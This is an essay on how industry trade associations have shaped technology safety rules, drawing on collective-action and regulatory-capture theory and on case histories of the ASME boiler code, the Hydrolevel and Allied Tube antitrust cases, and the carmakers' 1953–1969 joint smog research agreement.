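# How Industry Trade Associations Have Shaped Technology Safety Rules, and What That Suggests for AI

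## What trade associations do and how they reach safety rules

A trade association is funded and governed by competing firms in one industry to pursue their common interests. The United States alone has thousands of national associations, including ones for makers of chemicals, paint, paper and cars. They lobby and litigate for their industry, and they offer members services such as market information, training and group discounts. For more than a century they have also helped shape safety rules for technologies, from steam boilers to, most recently, artificial intelligence. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about the effect. An association may skew a public rule to increase its members' profits, but it may also be the only organization that has collected the facts needed to write a sensible one.

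Member firms pay for the association through dues and fees, and a board of their executives sets its policy, as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Joining is voluntary, so a firm that dislikes what the association asks of it can leave, and the staff worry constantly about keeping members. An association that speaks for "the industry" may be speaking mostly for its largest firms. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, cited a finding that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members bore nearly 50 percent of the cost. In the National Association of Manufacturers, which takes members from many industries, under one percent of the members had held 63 percent of the directorships.

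Trade associations are easy to confuse with three other kinds of body. A professional society has individual members, such as engineers, and may write standards, but firms do not run it. A standards body writes technical specifications, such as how thick a boiler plate must be, which are not binding until a law, regulator, insurer or contract requires them. A regulator is a public agency with legal power to compel and punish. These distinctions are less clear in practice, because the engineers on a society's committees usually work for firms in the industry.

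### Four routes to a safety rule

Trade associations run joint research and forums in which competitors pool what they know about a hazard. In the 1950s, for example, American carmakers studied exhaust fumes together through their association. Associations also write voluntary codes of conduct for their members, such as Responsible Care, which the American chemical makers' association adopted in 1989. They draft bills and lobby for them. When California's legislature hurried through a data privacy act in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative, it relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). Text that an interest group offers to legislators in several states or countries is called model legislation. Associations also send people to the committees that write technical standards, which law may later adopt. Many American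 states and cities, for example, give legal force to the National Electrical Code, which a private body writes with manufacturers' representatives on its panels.

Outsiders can see much more of some routes than others. A bill needs a public vote, but a technical standard can become law when a statute simply names it, and few legislators will have read the standard. This is one reason antitrust law limits what competitors may do on standards committees. An industry can also use one route to influence another. If it has a voluntary code, it can point to the code when a legislator proposes a binding rule, and Nash concludes that the chemical, oil and forestry industries used their codes largely in this defensive way.

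### Why rivals cooperate, and why they stop

Firms that compete on price have strong reasons to act together on safety because they share a reputation and face the same threat of regulation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in March 1989, the public thought worse of the whole industry, not just Exxon. A trade journal urged oil companies to rebuild trust as a group, since responsible conduct by individual firms would not be enough. In 1990, the American Petroleum Institute launched an environmental code.

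Yet codes of this kind are rare. Nash found that about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written codes of environmental management. The codes appeared mostly in industries that the public distrusted, that a few large companies dominated, and that sold raw materials to other firms and so had few satisfied customers among the public. Drug makers, whose products also do a great deal of harm, had no code and no plans for one. The industry felt no need because patients see the benefit of a medicine for themselves.

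Olson's book explains this rarity. Before it, most social scientists assumed that people or firms with a common interest would act on it. Olson argued that members of a large group will not, even if they are rational and agree on the goal, unless they are forced to contribute or rewarded separately for doing so. The obstacle is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit, such as an industry's good name, without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an eighteenth-century version of the idea from David Hume, who observed that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others.

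In a hypothetical industry of ten equal firms, each firm can spend $1 million on safety. Each $1 million yields $3 million in public trust and avoided lawsuits, a benefit all ten share equally. If every firm pays, the industry spends $10 million and gains $30 million, so each firm comes out $2 million ahead. But each firm gets back only $0.3 million from its own $1 million, and the other $2.7 million goes to its rivals.

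| Other firms that pay | Firm's net gain if it pays ($ million) | Firm's net gain if it does not ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A firm is $0.7 million better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten firms reason this way, nobody pays, so nobody gains anything.

In Olson's account, a member gains by paying the whole cost of a shared good itself if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*, where *C* is the cost of the good, *V* is its value to the whole group, and *F* is the fraction of that value that goes to the member. Here *C*/*V* is one third, so a firm must receive over a third of the benefit to gain by paying alone. Suppose one large firm receives 40 percent. Its $1 million brings it $1.2 million, so it pays. The nine small firms then get $0.2 million each for nothing, a pattern that Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.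 The industry still gets only $3 million of benefit out of a possible $30 million. Olson argued that small or unequal groups do provide some of the shared good, but much less than would be best for them all.

A threat from outside can change firms' incentives. If a legislature will impose a rule costing every firm $2 million unless all ten spend their $1 million voluntarily, a firm that holds back saves $0.7 million but then faces a $2 million bill, so all ten pay. This depends on the legislature noticing a single holdout and acting on it. If it would tolerate two or three, each firm can hope to be one of them.

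The same formula applies to lobbying against a costly rule, which is also a shared good but costs little relative to what it saves. If a $1 million campaign saves the ten equal firms a combined $50 million, the threshold falls from a third to a fiftieth, and any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. An industry should therefore find it much easier to organize against a safety rule than to make its own members spend money on safety. The people the rule would protect would find it even harder to organize, since there may be millions of them and none has a large enough share of the benefit to make the effort worthwhile.

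Olson argued that single industries organize more easily than business as a whole because they are small groups. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Associations also keep members by offering them exclusive services, such as trade statistics, credit references and help collecting bills. Business as a whole has the trouble organizing that large groups usually have, and it failed to stop progressive taxation and social welfare laws. By this reasoning, an association is strongest on narrow questions that no other organized group is watching, and many technical safety rules are questions of that kind.

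### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself and the regulation works mainly for its benefit. Industries want to use the state's power to coerce for four things: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Because cash subsidies attract newcomers who share the money, an industry with political power will usually try to control who may enter. Stigler took from Olson the point that compact groups of producers organize more easily than consumers, according to the economics magazine ProMarket (2021). Stigler's pessimistic view became known as "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his article never used the phrase.

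One of Stigler's examples is the truck weight limits that every American state had in the early 1930s, which resemble ordinary safety rules. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroad hauls were long and the railroads had less to fear, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain as protection for roads. The statistics are more ambiguous, because good roads can bear heavier trucks, and even a legislature with no thought for the railroads would have set looser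 limits where roads were good.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring who was responsible for a rule from who gained by it, since nearly any rule leaves somebody better off. Their example is a workplace limit on cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had met the limit, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the rule would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

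They therefore define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

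A motive alone is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that this high standard will miss some real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake at present, and it leads people to abolish rules that needed repair. They therefore distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced.

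Carpenter and Moss also break with Stigler over what captured rules look like. Stigler described industries that wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. In the more plausible cases from recent decades, firms have instead worked to make rules weaker, cheaper to follow or less often enforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One means can be preemption, in which a higher-level law stops lower levels of government from making their own, often stricter, rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that states could not apply their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. Preemption appeals to associations because one national rule costs less to follow, and less to lobby over, than fifty state rules. But preemption is not capture in itself, and people may end up safer if a strict national rule replaces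 patchy state ones. Much depends on whether the national rule is a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not.

### Lobbying as help

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that lobbying usually works by pressuring legislators to do what they otherwise would not, as both Stigler's theory and the everyday idea of lobbying suggest. Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy or change votes. Their contributions are also too small to buy votes. One careful study of farm bills found that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 per vote in 1985 and $130 in 1990. And public interest groups with no money to give still get meetings and invitations to testify.

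Hall and Deardorff argue that all of this makes sense if lobbying is a subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff for. A lobbyist gives a friendly legislator free research, political intelligence and drafting, and the legislator then does more of what they already wanted to do. Because the two share a goal, the lobbyist has little reason to lie. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes persuade legislators too, chiefly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions rarely occur together.

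This is a kinder picture than Stigler's, though the paper does not present it as entirely comforting. The help goes to causes that can afford lobbyists, and business can afford the most. The paper describes the result as one in which "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Legislators spend more of their working hours on the industry's concerns than on anyone else's, even though nobody takes a bribe or changes sides.

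Dickinson describes a similar dependence in technology regulation. Agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even good ones cannot see from outside how a product behaves in use, so officials ask the firms. Large firms may then propose their own internal practices as the standard, knowing that smaller rivals will find it hard to meet. Dickinson argues against new technology-specific laws in general, so he has reason to stress this danger, but he grants that the California privacy act expanded users' rights despite the industry's influence on it.

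Industry help with a rule can therefore have quite different results, three of which matter for judging a particular case. The result is capture if it meets Carpenter and Moss's test. It is expertise transfer if technical knowledge that firms held reaches regulators, rivals or standards in a form that improves safety. It is self-regulation if an industry sets, and sometimes enforces, rules for its own members. Self-regulation works if members behave more safely than they would have without it. One association can produce more than one of these results, even in the same decade. Intent is usually the hardest thing to establish, because the evidence is in the files of the firms and their association. Without those files, an investigator may be able to show that a rule moved in the industry's favor but be unable to prove capture.

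## Boilers and electrical conduit: safety standards written by committee

Two American antitrust cases revealed that companies had used a safety standards committee against a competitor. One case concerned a safety device for steam boilers, and the other concerned conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Yet the boiler committee also wrote a code that most American states adopted as law, and its early history is one of the better arguments for letting an industry's own engineers help write the rules.

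### From a shoe factory to a boiler code

Boiler explosions were common in nineteenth-century America. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reported that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other kind of business. Boilers were dangerous because of the energy they stored. *Steam*, a manual from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, repeated an engineer's estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds of pressure held enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

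Hartford had to pay when an insured boiler blew up, so its inspectors looked for faults beforehand. A January 1890 issue of its journal, The Locomotive, listed 8,746 defects, including fractured plates, overloaded safety valves and boilers with no pressure gauge.

On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at R. B. Grover & Company's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The boiler, an old one kept as a backup, shot up through three floors and the roof, according to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Burning coals and broken gas lines set fire to the wreckage. "The entire country was profoundly shocked," according to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905). C. E. Roberts, a Hartford manager, saw no carelessness and blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover", according to the contractor J. F. Ahern's *History of the American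 Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). If he was right, a careful operator could not have prevented the explosion, and the remedy had to be a change in how firms designed and built boilers.

Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules and in 1907 passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", and ASME helped overcome their objections. The first rules filled three pages. They limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for plugs and rivets. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits the society with assembling the board, while another of its histories credits the state. The second version seems more likely, since Massachusetts still has a board of that name.

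Other states could write different rules, and a manufacturer had to meet the rules of every state it sold in. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes the campaigner C. E. Gorton, who had seen a boiler carrying 22 stamps for the various state standards. Even manufacturers who disliked regulation therefore had a reason to want one good national code.

In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a boiler code. ASME is a professional society, but Meier was also president of a boiler company and an active member of the American Boiler Manufacturers Association, according to ASME. John A. Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote the code. Manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part, though some boiler makers and railroad managers opposed the result. The first edition was dated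 1914 and came out in 1915.

The manufacturers knew how to build boilers and had a commercial reason to want uniform rules. The insurers had decades of records on how boilers failed. The engineers could turn this knowledge into a specification and publish it under the name of a society that no single firm controlled. This is a fairly pure case of expertise transfer, and it happened only after a state had shown it was willing to legislate.

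ASME could not make anyone follow its code. The American Uniform Boiler Law Society, a separate body that Gorton chaired, urged the states to adopt it, so the code's drafters did not lobby for it.

### How much safer boilers became

ASME says its code has "contributed significantly to public safety". Explosions on the scale of Brockton have since become very rare in the United States, but it is hard to say how far the code was responsible. Hartford's early counts are an unreliable baseline, because many explosions went unrecorded. *Steam* gives 198 recorded explosions in 1887, with 652 people killed or badly hurt, and a ten-year average about the same as the figures for 1880 and 1887. American industry was growing quickly in that decade, and if the number of boilers grew with it while explosions stayed level, the risk per boiler was already falling a generation before the code.

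Several other changes could have reduced deaths after 1915. Steel and methods of joining plates improved, insurers kept inspecting boilers, and some states licensed boiler operators. Electric motors let factories buy power from a distant station instead of running a boiler beneath the workers. The first rules also did not end explosions where they applied. On December 29, 1910, three years after the Massachusetts law, a boiler explosion at an ice company near Pittsfield killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

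The boiler code probably helped. It set minimum requirements for materials and construction, and an inspector checked each boiler against them before the maker could stamp it. A fair test of the code's effect would compare deaths per boiler in states that adopted it early with those in states that adopted it late.

### How a private code becomes law

A statute or agency rule can give a private standard legal force by naming it, which lawyers call adoption by reference. In Massachusetts, for example, the board once wrote its own three pages of rules. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Scope and Authority* now lets it adopt rules "formulated by a recognized engineering organization", and the code's *Standards Adopted* requires manufacturers to build boilers to the ASME standards, or other recognized engineering standards, in effect at the time of manufacture. Under such wording, a committee's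 revision can change what a manufacturer must do without a new vote by the legislature. Other references name a dated edition, such as the 2019 refrigeration standard in the same Massachusetts rule, so officials must update the rule to adopt a newer edition.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House budget office. Under that office's guidance, a consensus body should be open to those affected, balanced between interests, bound by due process and able to hear appeals.

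Forty-six states and all but one Canadian province had adopted the boiler code when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). A code with that reach can also keep competitors out. ASME licensed manufacturers to put its stamp on boilers that met the code, and buyers and state inspectors took the stamp as quick proof of compliance. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, made up of the chief inspectors of states and cities that used the code, had a second stamp. The U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust complaint, *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1970), accused both bodies of refusing their stamps to all manufacturers outside the United States and Canada since at least 1949.

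The government's lawyers did not object to the code's safety requirements, but alleged that many foreign makers could meet them and that the refusals protected domestic makers in a market worth over $1 billion a year. In 1969, seven of the nine members of the boiler committee's executive committee worked for boiler makers, their suppliers or insurers that did business with them. ASME and the National Board consented to a judgment without a trial and without admitting anything. The judgment, *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1972), ordered them to treat foreign and domestic makers alike. The allegation closely resembles Stigler's account of regulation as a barrier to newcomers.

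### Hydrolevel: a loaded question

ASME's next antitrust case, which reached the Supreme Court, concerned the low-water fuel cutoff. This device stops the fuel before the water in a boiler falls so low that the boiler overheats and can explode. The code required a cutoff "so located" that it stopped the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass on the boiler's side.

McDonnell & Miller had led this market for decades with a float-operated fuel cutoff. In 1965 a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff that used an electric probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the level kept dropping briefly below the probe, and the device cut the fuel when nothing was wrong. Hydrolevel therefore added a 60-to-90-second delay. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a large customer of McDonnell & Miller, decided to switch to the probe.

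The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described what followed in *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981). John James, McDonnell & Miller's vice president for research, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code for heating boilers. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president at Hartford, the insurer that had counted the explosions. In March 1971 the two men met with the president and the sales chief of McDonnell & Miller, and they agreed to send ASME a question about time delays. James and Hardin worded the question to draw a negative answer, and the sales chief signed it.

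The letter reached the secretary of ASME's boiler committee, a full-time employee, who followed the rules and passed it to the chairman of the proper subcommittee, Hardin. The rules also let a chairman answer alone if the code itself supplied the answer, and Hardin decided that it did. He drafted the reply to a question he had helped write, and nobody reviewed it. The secretary sent the reply on ASME's stationery on April 29. It warned that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" against the water falling to a dangerous point. The appeals court pointed out that this did not follow, because a cutoff mounted high enough above the danger line would stop the fuel in time even after a delay.

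McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the letter to customers. Hydrolevel learned of it in 1972 from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James had replaced Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but helped draft a critical part of its answer. The answer upheld part of the original reply, and customers kept resisting the product. After James's part in the first letter became public, Hydrolevel sued. The jury found $3.3 million in damages. The trial judge subtracted $800,000 that other defendants had paid to settle and tripled the rest, as antitrust law requires, which came to $7.5 million. The appeals court upheld the finding against ASME but ordered a new trial on the amount.

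ASME's lawyer barely disputed these events. At the January 1982 argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, he conceded that "the loaded letter got a loaded response" and that salesmen had used the response unfairly. He argued instead that Hardin and James had acted for McDonnell & Miller, and that the society had neither known about the scheme nor gained from it. The Court rejected this defense because the two men had spoken with ASME's apparent authority, and the society's reputation had made the response damaging. The justices also reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for abuses it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its volunteers' conduct.

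### Allied Tube: 230 new members

The steel makers in the conduit case acted openly. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt with little change. The association's members included firefighters, insurers, unions, doctors and officials as well as industry. Many insurers would not cover a building that violated the code, and testing laboratories normally would not list a product that did not meet it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, and steel makers had nearly the whole market.

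The maker of a plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product too. It claimed plastic was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But the fear that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had a scientific basis. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and sales agents to plan a response. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), they recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies and their allies paid over $100,000 in membership fees and expenses.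 At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies and hand signals told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke on the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion.

The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, only about 164 other people opposed it. The plastic maker appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them, and let the vote stand.

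The plastic maker sued. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but had still "subverted" the process. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, before tripling. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the association was like a legislature and that Allied had merely lobbied it. Since the 1961 *Noerr* decision, firms have been free to petition the government together, even when they hope to hurt a competitor.

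The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that Allied had no such immunity. The Court accepted that most of the harm to competition came from governments adopting the code. But no government had given the association official authority, and some of the people who voted on the code stood to gain from excluding a rival. The damages, however, covered only the code's own effect in the market, such as the stigma of lacking approval, and firms may still ask a state legislature directly to ban a rival's product.

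### The antitrust rule

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp traces how courts' treatment of private standards has changed. The Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. In the 1960s it came close to treating private safety standards as automatically illegal. Courts now judge genuine standard-setting under the "rule of reason", looking at its effects case by case. A challenger must show that the standards body has market power, as industry-wide bodies usually do, and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality.

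Most standards survive this test. Hovenkamp treats *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, as the leading decision. The court required a rejected manufacturer to show either discrimination in favor of its competitors or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Courts give much less leeway to a bare agreement among rivals to hold back a technology, which is what the government alleged in its 1969 smog case against the carmakers. Hovenkamp expects the same distinction to apply to AI companies.

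Procedure matters because judges are poorly placed to decide which boiler part is safer. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that antitrust law tolerates standard-setting by competitors only on the understanding that they do it impartially. Following the association's rules is no defense if those rules let members bias the outcome in their own favor.

These cases were about competition, and neither verdict depended on proof that anyone was less safe. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called the question of which cutoff was better "obviously irrelevant". The fire association's 1984 code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of fewer than three stories, so the fear of fumes in tall buildings was not just a pretext. But plastic conduit spread quickly after the association reversed itself, and it is now in wide use, as Hovenkamp notes. By Carpenter and Moss's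 test for capture, the evidence that firms meant to bend a standard and succeeded is unusually strong in both cases, but the evidence that the public was worse off as a result is weaker.

### Who decided, who could appeal and who paid for accidents

Industry people sat on all these committees, so their presence alone doesn't explain why one code worked while firms abused other decisions. Manufacturers on the boiler committee wrote a general code that covered their own products too, in front of users and officials with other interests. The Hydrolevel letter concerned a feature of one competitor's product, and two men controlled both the inquiry and the reply. At the fire association, the expert panel had decided on the technical merits, but people who had no part in that work outvoted it.

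Neither victim had a useful appeal. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the subcommittee that James now chaired. The fire association's board asked only whether the steel group had broken a rule, and the group had planned its actions to avoid breaking any.

The two cases also differed in who paid for accidents. An insurer pays when a boiler explodes, whoever built it, so Hartford had good reason to want sound rules for every maker. Steel companies would gain sales if the code excluded plastic conduit, and would pay nothing if buildings got a worse product as a result. But Hardin, who worked for Hartford, still helped one boiler supplier against another. The *Hydrolevel* decision made the standards body itself liable, so it could owe triple damages for a letter that one volunteer had drafted.

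## Car smog: the carmakers' joint research agreement, 1953–1969

In January 1969, the U.S. Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a committee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, to avoid competing with each other. The committee did real research on smog, but according to the government, the carmakers also used it to make sure that none of them cleaned up its cars before the others. This differs from the boiler and conduit cases, in which firms used a standards committee against a competitor.

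### Tracing smog to cars

When Los Angeles County created an air pollution control district in 1947, officials targeted visible pollution, such as smoke from burning oil and rubbish. But no known pollutant explained the stinging eyes and damaged crops. A. J. Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology, working full time for the district, traced them to hydrocarbons, the compounds in gasoline vapor. These seemed harmless alone, but in sunlight they reacted with ozone and other substances to form an irritating haze. A 1953 legislative report gave this account, which the carmakers later reprinted in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971).

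In 1948 oil refineries and storage tanks gave off about 1,100 tons of hydrocarbons a day, more than the roughly 850 tons from motor vehicles. The oil industry then began to recover its vapors while the number of cars kept growing. By 1959 the district blamed car exhaust for 60 to 66 percent of the smog that irritated eyes and damaged crops. Cars also gave off hydrocarbons that evaporated from the fuel tank and carburetor, or that leaked past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing beneath them, and from there into the air.

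### One committee and one contract

The association set up its Vehicle Combustion Products Committee in 1953, and in 1958 it told California legislators that the program cost about $1 million a year. Engineers first hoped to remove much of the smog from cars with a simple device that cut off the fuel when a car slowed down. Better instruments then showed that slowing down caused less than a quarter of that smog, rather than more than half. This finding saved Los Angeles from fitting three million cars with the wrong device. Researchers turned to the exhaust system, where a catalytic converter could oxidize unburned fuel with a catalyst or an afterburner could burn it in a small furnace. The district's witnesses unanimously praised the association's research team, but six years into the program, legislators reported that there was still no device that could be fitted to cars already in use.

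On July 1, 1955, the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each of them use the others' patents on pollution controls without royalties. They also promised to exchange all their technical data on these devices, under the direction of the association's committee. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), Manuel Real, the federal judge who handled the later lawsuits, described a further promise that no carmaker would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed.

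Sharing data let small carmakers benefit from General Motors' laboratories. But the companies had also promised to wait for one another before using a new device, so any of them could delay its rivals. Because a company that found a good device had to share it and get the others' permission to use it, carmakers had little to gain from being first and little to fear from falling behind.

### What the government alleged

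The Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, and listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. Fifteen states repeated the charges almost word for word in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the carmakers had agreed:

- to develop, make and install pollution controls on a non-competitive basis;
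- to appraise outsiders' patents jointly, and to insist that all of them get the same terms if an outsider licensed any one of them;
- to install devices only on a date they had all agreed on;
- to limit publicity about their research.

The patent terms could hold down what carmakers paid inventors, even without an explicit agreement on price. An inventor with a good device would normally sell it to whichever carmaker would pay most to have it first. If every carmaker was entitled to the same terms, no buyer could gain an advantage over the others, so none had much reason to bid high.

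The government's simplest example was a device that fed crankcase gases back into the engine to be burned. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time's *Autos* column of January 1969. The carmakers installed it on 1961 models in California and on 1963 models elsewhere. The government alleged that they could have installed it nationally on 1962 models, and that at least some were willing to, but that they agreed in 1961 to wait a year. It also accused them of agreeing in late 1962 to delay an improved version that California planned to make mandatory.

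### The 1964 test

The exhaust was a harder engineering problem. The government accused industry executives of lying when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models.

California's law required exhaust controls only after the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board had approved at least two devices. If only the carmakers could build such devices, and all of them held back, the requirement might never take effect. But the law also meant that any outside firm with a working device could expect a large market. In 1964, Time's *Autos* column reported that four partnerships of outside firms, which included the chemical companies W. R. Grace and American Cyanamid, had spent some $20 million developing devices.

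They had all applied for approval in 1961, and on June 17, 1964, the board approved all four devices. Three were catalytic converters for new cars from the 1966 model year on. The fourth was an afterburner for 1962 and later models, so it could also go on used cars. The board found that each met the state's exhaust limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. Exhaust controls would now be compulsory on new cars from 1966, as Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that July.

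On August 12, eight weeks after the approvals, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that they would meet the requirement on most of their 1966 models. They did so with their own systems. Chrysler adjusted the carburetor and ignition so that the engine burned its fuel more completely. The other three used a pump that blew air into the exhaust ports to keep leftover fuel burning. The board exempted only about 2 percent of American-made vehicles, for which it found no practical method.

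The 1966 date was therefore possible, but it is less clear whether the executives knew it. Chrysler had applied for approval of its system in July 1963, almost a year before the outsiders got theirs, so at least one carmaker believed its system worked. General Motors, Ford and American Motors applied only in September and October 1964, which fits the government's claim that the outsiders forced them to act. The outsiders' devices, however, were still some way from mass production. The board's staff noted that they had no adequate data on how the afterburner held up beyond 12,000 miles, and that a carmaker would have to adapt it to its many models. A cautious engineer could honestly have doubted that the industry would be ready, but the evidence fell well short of showing that the date was "impossible".

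The outside firms got little for their $20 million. The carmakers did not need their devices, and in 1965 the legislature dropped compulsory maintenance. The board then restricted its approval of all four devices because it doubted that they would still meet the limits after a year without servicing. The afterburner cost $85 to $90, above the state's $65 ceiling for devices on used cars. By March 1966 one of the suppliers wanted some assurance about the legislature's plans before it put millions more into production. Although outside competition had worked once, these firms now had much less reason to try again.

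### A decree and no verdict

A grand jury investigated the carmakers for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The government then brought a civil suit and, after eight months of negotiation, settled it with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial. States, counties and cities asked the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, to reject the decree. They wanted either a trial or an admission of liability, which would have helped them in their own suits for triple damages. The carmakers refused to admit liability. The court approved the decree on October 29, 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed it the following March.

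The decree forbade the carmakers to share confidential information on emission controls or to conspire to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later relaxed the decree, but its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still prohibited the carmakers from agreeing to delay installing emission control devices or to restrict each firm's choice of installation date. The carmakers also had to give anyone who asked a license to the patents they had pooled before the decree, without charging royalties of their own.

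No court decided whether the allegations were true. The judge who approved the decree said the government's case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory." In 1973 Judge Real dismissed 34 follow-on suits, most of them from states. By then the plaintiffs had stopped trying to prove any specific delay in developing devices, or any plot to keep outside manufacturers out of the market. Real assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay installing devices they already had, but he ruled that the purpose of antitrust law is to protect competition and that he could not use it to make the carmakers refit old cars to clean the air. The grand jury's evidence, which might have shown what the carmakers intended, stayed with the Justice Department, and litigants had to show good cause to see it.

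General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) sets out the carmakers' defense. They said they had started to cooperate because California officials pressed them to, years before any law required exhaust controls. They argued that drivers would not pay extra for a device that did nothing for a car's performance, so there was no normal competition to suppress. They also said that industry and government needed an agreed way to measure exhaust, which no company could settle alone, and that the patent pool was open and royalty-free. Chrysler warned that the suit would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work the government said it wanted.

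Much of this is persuasive. The 1982 judgment lists the technical reports that passed through the committee between 1967 and 1969, including a General Motors paper on trapping fuel vapor in charcoal and 63 pages from Toyota on nitrogen oxides from small engines. The companies were sharing expertise, even though Real thought the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular". He also noted that a cross-licensing agreement is not illegal in itself.

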